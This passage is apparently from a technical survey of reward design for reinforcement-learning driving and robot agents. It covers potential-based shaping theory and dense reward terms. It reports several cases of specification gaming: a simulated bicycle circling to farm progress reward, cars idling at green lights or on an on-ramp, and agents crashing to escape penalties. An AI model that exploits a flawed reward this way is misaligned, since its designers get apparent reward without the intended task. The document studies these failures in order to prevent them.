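*SceneFactory* includes an idle penalty to discourage the policy from learning to stop and wait. The penalty would not be enough on its own, because a car parked straight in the middle of its lane loses 0.05 per step for idling but earns 0.08 for its position, a net gain of 0.03. At γ = 0.99, parking forever is worth 3. The car takes 30 steps per second, so if the goal is 10 seconds away, discounting reduces its reward from 45 to 2.2. Driving there at 10 metres per second earns about 63 more from the progress term, which supplies nearly all of the incentive to drive.

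Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, and Rowe and colleagues both base their rewards on that of an earlier system, Gigaflow, which may be why their movement bonuses match. (Rowe and colleagues vary the coefficient between cars during training, so the figure given for them is the setting they use afterwards.) The bonus is small compared with the rest of the reward. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a car driving at the speed limit reaches a waypoint about every five seconds, which earns it roughly 20 times as much as the bonus for moving. Their cars still got stuck in 17% of CARLA test scenarios. Some tried to pass a vehicle, met oncoming traffic and stopped, and neither side gave way. Others stopped halfway through tight turns with enough room to continue, possibly because they had never met such turns in training. A larger movement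 bonus might not fix either problem.

Rowe and colleagues also include a time penalty to discourage stalling, but the formula as printed applies it only when the car is moving or accelerating, so a car at rest incurs no time penalty. The penalty is a hundredth the size of the speed bonus, so this exemption probably makes little difference to a car with a goal to reach.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small car-like robot to manoeuvre out of tight spaces. On each step the robot earns a reward equal to its speed plus its rate of turn, in either direction, which they say discourages freezing. The robot steers with its front wheels and cannot turn without moving, but Morad and colleagues' agent would have earned more by spinning if it had received the same reward.

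*X-NavDP* (2026), a navigation system for several kinds of robot, penalises a robot that moves less than 0.2 metres in six seconds, even if it is spinning, and ends the episode after 12 seconds without movement. Each simulator step also carries a penalty of 0.025. Ending the episode early would avoid further step penalties, so the immobility penalty helps prevent the robot from learning to get stuck to avoid them.

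A rule against idling can make up for a weakness in the reward. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the car a progress reward of 60 times the fraction of the distance to the goal it has covered. If the car receives this on every step, as the formula suggests, a car that stops halfway keeps collecting 30 per step. The episode also ends when the car idles or fails to start, which limits how long it can collect this reward while stopped.

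These terms are mostly design choices, made because of what the designers expected the agent to do without them. Some agents manage without any such term. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cars trained with only a sparse goal reward and penalties reached 99.8% of their goals.

### What happens when researchers remove a term

A few papers from 2026 measure the effect of individual reward terms by retraining without them. *DriveMLP* (2026) removed the speed reward from a driving planner and tested it on nuPlan. The score fell from 90.4 to 87.4 when other vehicles followed recorded paths, and from 86.5 to 84.9 when they reacted. A car that makes too little progress scores zero on nuPlan, so few cars can have stopped altogether. Another reward term, based on a distance, was evidently enough to keep them moving. Using that distance without rescaling it lowered the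 two scores much further, to 50.5 and 47.6.

*ZeroVLN* (2026) tested four reward terms, none of which simply rewarded speed, on a robot that navigates with the help of a model that processes images and text. The reward for first arriving at the goal mattered most for reaching it. Removing that reward severely reduced performance on every measure, especially the share of runs in which the robot reached the goal at any point. Without the separate reward for ending the run successfully, the robot still visited the goal but often failed to finish there. Removing the reward for getting closer to the goal, or the one for discovering new information, weakened or destabilised training.

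A car trained without a reward for movement may learn to crash rather than park. *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model car that lost reward in proportion to its distance from the centre of the lane and lost 10 for leaving the track, which ended the episode. With no reward for speed, the car learned to crash as fast as possible to escape further penalties. The designers then added a speed reward, which they say also stops the car from finding the centre of the lane and staying there. They predicted this parking but did not observe it. Parking would have been the better policy under the first reward, since a car at rest in the exact centre loses nothing.

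*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports the reverse test, in which the researchers removed the collision penalty and kept the shaping terms. Of two earlier methods trained this way, ChatScene-PPO had a collision rate of 0.81, while VLM-RL had a rate of 0.17 despite a higher average speed. Shaping terms can thus discourage some collisions without a collision penalty, but how well they do so depends heavily on the method.

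## Potential-based shaping and why it cannot make a collision-only agent drive

Rewards that exist only to guide learning are common in driving research. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used such shaping, for example by rewarding the car for steering straight or for passing other vehicles. An agent can end up collecting the extra reward at the expense of the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of shaping that avoids this danger because it never changes which policies are best, which also means it can't make driving the best policy when the best policy is to stay parked.

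### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, usually higher for states closer to the goal. On each step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F does not change which policies are optimal, whatever Φ is. The online notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with related results from 1975.

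The proof adds up the shaping rewards along one run. With discounting, the first three are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps, the sum is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the run goes on. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The cancellation happens on every run, whatever the agent can observe. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only their immediate surroundings.

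The potential-based form is also necessary if shaping must preserve the optimal policy in every possible world. The only other change that does so is rescaling the whole reward. Suppose two equally long routes between the same two states collect different totals of shaping reward, which no potential can produce. In some world, the task reward favours the route with the lower total by less than this difference, so the shaping reverses the choice. In a particular world, shaping that is not potential-based may still be harmless. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against concluding that all useful shaping must be potential-based. For example, a bonus given only for waiting is not potential-based, but it leaves the parked car optimal on the ten-cell road under a collision-only reward.

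### A distance potential on the ten-cell road

The obvious potential for the ten-cell road is minus the distance to the goal, so Φ is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, a car that waits at the start receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step. If it waits forever, these rewards add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 after discounting. A car that drives receives 1.09 for its first move and slightly less for each later one, down to 1 for the last. Its discounted rewards also add up to 10.

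A crash doesn't change the total shaping reward, provided that the potential is zero once the episode has ended. The parked car therefore remains optimal, with a shaped return of 10. A perfect driver also gets 10, and the skilled driver gets 9.82 after losing an average of 0.18 to collisions.

The guarantee depends on the reward for waiting, even though that reward may look like a mistake. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split F into a progress part, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a part that the agent receives even if it doesn't move, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). On the ten-cell road, the second part is 0.01 times the remaining distance. A car that delays receives exactly enough from this part to make up for the discount on its later progress.

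A more sophisticated potential would make no difference. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) learns its potential from a vision-language model and keeps improving it during training. The guarantee still holds if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential. Under a collision-only reward, those estimates would reflect collision risk but not the goal.

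If standing still results from a flaw in the objective, any term that fixes it must change the objective. Even with potential-based shaping, the designer has to decide how much arriving is worth compared with a crash.

### Why distance rewards produce movement anyway

Designers nevertheless find that rewarding an agent for approaching its goal gets it moving. One reason is that the usual reward is the reduction in distance, without the factor γ. With no discounting, this gives a total of 10 for arriving and 0 for waiting. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its undiscounted version assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, and a car that waits forever never reaches one. Klassen (2016) explains this assumption in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the original paper. The reduction in distance therefore changes the task, because it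 works like an arrival reward of 10 spread over the trip.

Discounting doesn't restore the tie between waiting and driving if the reward still leaves out γ. At γ = 0.99, waiting earns 0 and driving to the goal without a crash earns 9.56. This reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a penalty on every step of 0.01 times the remaining distance. Driving is better than waiting because of this penalty, which is 0.1 for a car waiting at the start and falls as the car approaches the goal.

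Even the exact formula can favour driving if episodes have a time limit. After waiting for 100 steps, the car has collected only 6.34, because the term γ¹⁰⁰Φ(s₁₀₀) is still −3.66 instead of zero. The skilled driver gets 9.82. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the general problem, which is that a finite limit makes the shaped return depend on where the agent ends up, so maximising it is a different task from maximising the original return.

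On the ten-cell road, the time limit acts as a penalty for finishing far from the goal, and the penalty shrinks as the limit grows. If the limit exceeds 402 steps, waiting for the whole episode is again better than driving at once. At γ = 0.92, the penalty is only about 0.002 even with a limit of 100 steps. A designer could therefore remove the car's reason to drive by lengthening the episodes or lowering γ, without changing the reward.

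Some rewards resemble potential-based shaping but rely on other terms to make the agent move. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Incremental Environment Complexity for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chaffre, Moras and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to reach a target in a cluttered room. The robot earned 500 for arriving and lost 550 for a collision. On other steps, it earned a reward based on the reduction in distance if it had moved closer, and lost 10 if it had not. Chaffre and colleagues relate the distance reward to a potential but acknowledge that their version may change the optimal policy. The 10-point penalty discourages standing still, because a robot that stays put for a full episode of 500 steps loses 5,000 before discounting, about nine times the collision penalty.

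A collision-only agent with correct shaping could also drive for a long time before learning to park. With the distance potential on the ten-cell road, a Q-learning agent whose estimates start at zero receives a reward of 1.09 for its first safe move and 0.1 for waiting, so it may well begin by driving. Once it drives as well as the skilled driver, delaying the trip by one step improves its expected return by less than 0.002, a difference that random variation can easily hide.

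### Potentials at the end of an episode

To preserve the optimal policies in an episodic task, a designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the unrewarded state whenever γ is above about 0.1.

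Grześ solves this by setting Φ to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Setting the last shaping reward to zero instead doesn't work, because the return then still depends on the potential of the second-to-last state.

The table shows the effects of different choices on the ten-cell road, with a collision penalty of 1, no arrival reward, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps. As before, the car can crash on purpose, and a crashed car stays in the cell it was leaving.

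| Potential of the final state | Wait | Crash at once | Novice drives | Skilled driver drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.18 |
| Zero at every ending | 10 | 9 | 9.13 | 9.82 |
| Zero at the goal or after a crash, minus the distance at the time limit | 6.34 | 9 | 9.13 | 9.82 |
| Minus the distance at every ending | 6.34 | −0.90 | 2.89 | 8.83 |

Only the second row keeps the original order. In the third, crashing at once gives a higher return than waiting, despite the collision penalty. This is because a crash cancels the car's negative potential, while a time-out leaves part of it in the return. The penalty would have to exceed 3.66 for waiting to be better. In the last row, the effective penalty for crashing grows with the car's distance from the goal, so the skilled driver should drive and the novice should park. The designer never chose those penalties, even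 though the resulting behavior may look sensible.

The correct potential at a time limit also depends on how the learning algorithm treats the limit. If the algorithm treats it only as a truncation, it still counts the rewards that would have followed, so the final state should keep its potential. A car that has waited 100 steps has collected 6.34. Continuing to wait would earn it another 10, worth 3.66 after discounting, which brings the total back to 10. If the designer also set the final potential to zero, the car would receive the 3.66 twice.

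Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), except at the end of an episode. At γ = 0.99, a survival bonus of 0.05 per step corresponds to a potential of −5. Potential-based shaping would also give the agent 5 on the step that ended the episode, so the agent would gain nothing by lasting longer. An ordinary survival bonus omits this final reward, so it changes the task.

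Setting final potentials to zero protects the optimal policy, but it can make training more dangerous. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one opening. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. The potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, though, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the better outcome.

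In the first 500,000 training steps, however, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. A potential based on the shortest safe path reduced this to 29%, probably because the straight-line potential also drew agents towards the lava instead of the opening. With a smaller field of view, 58% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, 43% with the shortest-path potential and 19% without shaping.

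Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of the cells beside the lava, but 56% of episodes still ended in the lava. A lower potential discourages the agent from entering those cells, but it also increases the reward for stepping from them into the lava.

### Shaping as a change of starting estimates

Potential-based shaping can still help with a learning failure. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for Q-learning, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as keeping the original reward and adding Φ(s) to the initial estimate of every action in state s.

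The proof compares two agents that have the same experiences. One receives shaping, and its estimates are Q. The other receives no shaping, and its estimates start higher by Φ(s). On its first update, the second agent's error is

r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action, it can move outside the maximum. The error becomes r + F + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the first agent's error. Both agents make the same correction, so their estimates still differ by Φ(s), and the argument repeats on the next update. Adding the same number to every action's estimate in a state doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. The two agents therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates, with or without some random choices. Bahrpeyma notes that the equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

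Suppose the ten-cell road has an arrival reward of 1, all estimates start at zero, and the designer adds the potential 1 − d/10, where d is the distance to the goal in cells. A safe first move now earns 0.099 immediately, before the effect of any arrival has spread back from the goal. For the skilled driver, the average shaped reward for a first move is 0.98 × 0.099 − 0.02, or about 0.08, so driving looks better than waiting from the outset. For the novice, the average is −0.12, because the novice still crashes too often for the first move to look worthwhile.

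Shaping does less for policy-gradient methods. It changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, so the gradient these methods follow doesn't change. With an arrival reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the novice still loses 0.77 on average by setting off, and its chance of setting off should fall as quickly as before. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the learned state values (the critic) shift by exactly −Φ(s), the updates are identical with and without shaping. Any benefit must therefore come from less noisy updates or from the period when the critic is still inaccurate.

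### Scale and offset

Ng and colleagues suggested using each state's value under the best policy, or an approximation of it, as the potential. With the exact values, every optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one. How much this potential helps still depends on the agent's initial Q-values. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko found that Q-learning with this potential improved quickly when the Q-values started at zero, but didn't converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

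The first update raises an action's estimate if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting estimate, and lowers it if the reward is smaller. If all estimates start at zero and ordinary steps earn nothing, a step towards the goal should therefore have a positive shaped reward, and waiting should not. On the final step, entering the goal earns the arrival reward minus Φ(s), which should be positive, while any other ending should earn less than zero. Müller and Kudenko conclude that the potential must lie between zero and the arrival reward.

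The table gives the immediate shaped rewards for three versions of the distance potential on the ten-cell road, with an arrival reward and a collision penalty of 1.

| Potential | Wait at the start | Safe first move | Crash at the start | Move from the last cell into the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d | 0.1 | 1.09 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 − d | 0 | 0.99 | −1 | −8 |
| 1 − d/10 | 0 | 0.099 | −1 | 0.1 |

All three have the same optimal policy, but only the third gives the right signal in every column. The first initially makes crashing look attractive, and the second makes arriving look bad.

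Müller and Kudenko recommend adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state to cancel the effects of the starting estimates and any fixed reward per step. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, they tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, and each time only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also cites earlier work finding that, for agents that mostly take the best-looking action, efficiency depends on how optimistic the starting estimates are relative to the potential.

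An offset that helps in one task can ruin performance in another. In MountainCar, where each step gives a reward of −1, the best results came from an offset that raises the reward on ordinary steps by 1. At γ = 0.99, this offset lowers every potential by 100, so the agent gets an extra 100 when it reaches the goal. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an episode normally ends when the agent fails, so the same offset would give it an extra 100 for letting the pole fall. Every offset that Müller and Kudenko tried there that lowered the potentials left performance close to zero.

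Time limits can cause a similar problem. On a grid where each step gave a reward of −1, the matching offset lowered the potentials by about 20. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the time limit, as Grześ recommends, so the agent also received a large shaping reward when it ran out of time. In some runs the agent found the goal quickly, but in others it kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

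Khabibullaev and Dandekar found a failure that an offset did not fix. In a maze with a wall instead of lava, where agents could see only a five-by-five area of cells, 3 of 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal, while all 10 trained without shaping did. The three failed agents moved in loops until time ran out and collected more undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8) than they would have by reaching the goal (2.1).

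The likely cause was the part of F that rewards an agent for staying far from the goal, so the researchers raised every non-final potential by 1, which turned this reward into a penalty. Two of ten new agents still never learned. The researchers suggest that the critic may have difficulty learning position-dependent values when it observes so little of the maze, or that the software's automatic rescaling of rewards may be the cause, but they tested neither explanation.

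## Dense terms that reward the wrong behaviour

Many dense reward terms are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. A common fault is that the agent can keep collecting the extra reward without getting closer to finishing the task. It may circle, wait or hang back, and in several documented cases the agent stopped because of a dense term rather than a collision penalty.

### Progress that an agent can earn twice

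The best-known case involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that an agent learned to balance it without a dense reward, using only a penalty for falling over, after about 500 falls on average. The agent chose how to turn the handlebars and how far to lean but had no control over its speed, so, like Kahn and colleagues' fixed-speed car, it couldn't avoid the penalty by standing still.

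In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They wrote that "[s]uch behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021, *Policy invariant explicit shaping*).

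Suppose the bicycle earns 1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal, the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the circle has a radius of 30 metres. On each lap the bicycle earns 60 for moving 60 metres closer and loses nothing for moving 60 metres away again. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 and ends the episode. The circling bicycle passes that total on its seventeenth lap and can keep earning until the episode ends.

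If the designer pays a for each metre of approach and charges b for each metre of retreat, a lap of diameter d earns

(a − b)d

If a car earns *a* for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses *b* for each metre it moves away, it gains reward on every lap of a circle whenever *b* is smaller than *a*. Making *b* larger than *a* turns circling into a loss, but it also penalises necessary detours. A car that backs 10 metres out of a dead end and later makes up the distance loses 10(*b* − *a*). Only *b* = *a* gives both a net reward of zero. This is the ordinary reward for reducing the distance to the goal, which differs from potential-based shaping only by the factor γ. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

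The bicycle would collect more reward by riding directly towards the goal and then looping just short of it than by circling near the start. A lap is 188 metres long, so circling earns about 0.32 per metre ridden, while riding straight towards the goal earns 1. Both kinds of failure therefore seem to have occurred. The reward favoured never arriving, and training produced a poor way of never arriving, perhaps because a steady turn is easier to learn than steering towards the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per metre, looping forever is worth about 32, so an arrival reward would have to exceed 32 to make the bicycle finish.

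OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that also went around in circles. It suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented this, and that training on many similar games could let an agent infer that finishing the race matters, although that inference could also go wrong.

### Rewards for holding a position

The bicycle had to move to earn its reward, but a term that depends on the agent's current state, rather than on a change in that state, can reward an agent for staying where it is.

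In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to find a spot where it could see a given target, such as a display it had to read. On each step the robot either moves forward by up to 0.35 metres or turns in place. It earns a reward of up to 0.2 for facing the target, even with a wall in between, and 2.5 for each metre it gets closer to the best viewpoint. It loses 0.05 on every step. It earns 10 for seeing the target and loses 10 for colliding or running out of time after 100 steps. During training, the robot often turned back and forth on the spot until time ran out.

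With these values, a robot that stands still and faces its target for the whole episode collects nearly 15 and then loses 10, for a return of about 5. The best viewpoint was 2.1 metres away on average, and a robot that goes straight there gets a return of about 14. A robot that stands still has therefore failed to learn the better policy. The failure is understandable, because a robot that either succeeds or crashes almost at once would get a higher return by standing still unless it succeeds more than about 60% of the time.

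The researchers added a penalty of 0.5 for any step on which the robot has stayed within about 9 centimetres of its last three positions. Waiting out the episode now returns about −43, while hitting a wall on the first step returns −10. The penalty therefore gives a robot that can't find its target a reason to crash, much as a large step cost does on the ten-cell road. If the robot learned to crash deliberately, it didn't do so often, since the trained policy found the target without a collision in 81% of tests in buildings it had not seen before.

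Cars can learn to wait for a similar reason. The reward for Roach, a reinforcement-learning driver for the CARLA simulator, adds separate terms for speed, position and heading. The speed term rewards the car for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward on every step. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) reports that after about 2 million training steps, the car sometimes waited at green lights until they turned red again. CARLA's lights often have long reds and short greens, so the car loses little reward by waiting through a green.

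A simplified example shows how little an agent may gain by driving instead of waiting at a traffic light. Suppose the speed term gives a reward of 1 per step at the right speed, which includes standing at a red light, and 0 for standing at a green one. If the light is red 80% of the time and γ = 0.99, waiting forever has a discounted return of about 80, while driving forever without a crash has a return of 100. If a crash ends the episode, driving is better only when the risk of a crash is below about 0.25% per step, which few agents could manage early in training. Many of Jaeger and colleagues' training runs did eventually escape from waiting, but one fully trained car still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and sped up again after passing it, presumably because slowing down made it more likely to catch the next red.

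In other cases the reward comes from what other vehicles do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among a larger number of simulated human drivers. The aim is to reduce total commute time, but the reward is the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a car waiting to merge from an on-ramp can raise the average by stopping there and never merging.

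Suppose the reward is the average speed of all cars, and 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second while a twentieth waits to merge. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 28.5. If it merges and all 20 cars then travel at 28, the average is 28. Stopping forever gives the higher reward whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than 1.5 metres per second. The fault is in the objective, because it gives a higher reward when 19 drivers arrive slightly sooner and the twentieth never arrives than when all 20 arrive.

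Rewarding shorter commutes directly would remove the incentive. For tasks where nobody can write down the true aim, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the policy for departing from a base policy, which here is a standard model of human driving. Their penalty compares how much time the two policies spend in each situation, not just how likely each is to brake or accelerate there. It can therefore penalise a policy that keeps a car on a ramp for most of an episode, even though stopping there briefly is normal.

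Laidlaw and colleagues measure the gap between the new policy and the base policy with the chi-squared divergence, which adds up p²/q over all situations and subtracts 1, where p is the share of time the new policy spends in a situation and q is the base policy's share. If human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends 90%, the divergence is about 809. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure, is only about 6. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty on the chi-squared divergence guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty can be smaller when the stand-in reward tracks the true one more closely. Comparing situations instead of single actions gave better results in all their test environments. Zhang and colleagues' highway results, which compare whole trajectories, are consistent with this.

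### Keeping too far from the walls

A term meant to prevent collisions can make an agent more cautious than the task requires. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian (2024), in *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small wheeled robot to race around a simulated track. They first rewarded throttle and penalised both collisions and coming close to the edge of the track. The robot's laps were longer because it stayed too far from the walls to take the quickest line, which touches the inside of each corner.

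A much simpler reward worked better. The robot earned T² on each step, where T is the throttle from 0 to 1, and the episode ended if the robot touched the boundary. Sivashangaran and colleagues call this reward sparse, but it varies with every change of throttle, so it is dense in the sense used here. Half throttle earns a quarter as much as full throttle, and standing still earns nothing. There is no collision penalty, but at γ = 0.99 a robot at full throttle loses up to 100 in discounted future reward if it touches the boundary. The robot learned to cut corners much like a professional racing driver.

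Then it failed on the real vehicle. In simulation the policy had learned to flick the steering rapidly from side to side, which exploited flaws in the physics engine, and the real robot zig-zagged. The researchers changed the reward to

5T², or −2 if the steering has just gone from full lock one way to full lock the other

Each such flick now incurs a penalty of 7 at full throttle. The penalty applies only at full lock, so a swing to 99% of full lock would not be penalised. The retrained policy still drove the real robot through a cluttered laboratory and a forest.

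Sivashangaran and colleagues give no lap times for the shaped rewards, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They do report that the racing policy explored 88% of a simulated field of trees and boulders without having trained there. Two policies trained in the field, on a shaped reward and for three times as many steps, explored 52% and 8%. The second kept circling in one area, despite a penalty for excessive steering. The policies differed in training environment as well as reward, and the researchers attribute much of the racing policy's success to the racetrack.

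### One simple reward against many terms

Jaeger and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained the same kind of driver in CARLA with Roach's reward and with a much simpler one, in which the reward on each step is

RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each factor p is 1 unless the car does something undesirable but sometimes necessary, such as speeding, which lowers it. A collision or another serious infraction ends the episode. T is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

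The route contains only 100 points, so neither circling nor waiting at a light earns anything extra. The formula also multiplies its terms, whereas Roach's reward adds them, so a parked car gets no credit for being in the right lane and pointing the right way. However, a car that crashes halfway gets up to 49 points and a parked car gets 0, so this reward fails the ordering test that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier ones. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an agent early in training isn't penalised for setting off. Most of the deterrent against crashing is the loss of the remaining route points, which, before discounting, falls from 50 at the halfway mark to 5 at 95% of the route.

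The better reward depended on the mini-batch size, the number of steps of experience used in each update of the policy's weights. The table gives CARLA's driving score (route completion reduced for infractions), averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's, with many terms | 34 | 2 |
| Simple route completion | 21 | 38 |

When trained with Roach's reward and the larger mini-batch, the car did not drive at all on many routes. It earned good rewards for position and heading while missing most of the reward for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches reduce the random variation that would otherwise help the policy escape a local optimum.

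Slow learning may also have contributed. The larger mini-batch uses four times as much experience per update, so if total experience was the same, the car had only a quarter as many updates. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. More training might have fixed this, although results with the simple reward improved by 17 points with the same larger mini-batch.

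Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. An agent trained with the simple reward for 300 million steps, with a mini-batch of 16,384, reached a driving score of 64. The original Roach scored 22, but it had a thirtieth of the experience and a narrower view of the road, so the reward accounts for only part of that gap. A rule-based driver with privileged information about the test scenarios scored 73.

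On nuPlan, the same method scored 91.3 when other vehicles followed recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted. The best earlier learned planner in the comparison scored 89.6 and 82.7, and a rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a survival bonus to the simple reward. The simulations always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route early, and the bonus gives the car a reason to avoid collisions after it finishes.

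### How such terms get into rewards

Most of these terms reward something that usually accompanies good driving. Knox and colleagues repeat the advice of two standard textbooks to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for fuel use could also discourage a sudden manoeuvre, but fuel is a real cost, and a correctly weighted penalty would almost never outweigh the one for a collision. Giving up some fuel economy for safety can make the trip better overall, whereas nobody benefits from staying in lane for its own sake.

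Knox and colleagues found that 13 of 19 driving papers clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. Of the 13, they examined eight closely, and none of those separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether shaping left the optimal policies unchanged. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of these discussed a drawback, that its racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track. Only three reported the return their policies earned. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from incomplete learning. Knox and colleagues also warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that the designer may notice only the faster learning.

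Designers usually settle on these terms by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ranked reward functions by how well the resulting agents performed the actual task. When they changed details of the experiment, such as the learning algorithm or its settings, the new rankings were largely unrelated to the old ones. A reward that works well with one algorithm may therefore work badly with another. In Jaeger and colleagues' table, two driving rewards swap order when only the mini-batch size changes. Knox and colleagues point out that this also makes many published comparisons unfair, because the reward suits whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning it.

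Booth and colleagues also observed experts designing rewards. The experts tended to set the numbers by judging how good each action was in each situation, but a learning algorithm maximises the total. The inspection robot's reward looks sensible for any single step, because facing the target is better than facing away and 0.2 is tiny beside the 10 for success. Over 100 steps, though, the 0.2 adds up to 20. The bicycle's designers likewise rated each metre of approach correctly but overlooked the total reward for a whole lap.

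### The case for shaping

Designers use dense terms because simpler rewards often fail. The true measure of success is often 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to learn from. Jaeger and colleagues report that earlier driving agents trained on simple rewards, such as forward speed with the episode ending at any infraction, succeeded only where there was no other traffic. Their own simple reward scored 13 points below Roach's at the usual mini-batch size, so researchers training at that scale had good reason to prefer the more complicated reward. Jaeger and colleagues also chose a learning algorithm that adds up rewards over many steps, and they caution that their reward may be harder to learn from with methods based on Q-learning.

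A designer can also keep the guidance out of the reward. Behboudian and colleagues studied an earlier method that turns arbitrary advice, such as "move right or down" on a grid with its goal in the bottom right corner, into a potential that the agent learns during training. They proved that this method can change the optimal policy, which its inventors had believed it could not, and found that a corrected version no longer sped up learning. Their replacement leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, by an amount that gradually shrinks to zero. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning, and the agent eventually found the best policy even when the advice was misleading.

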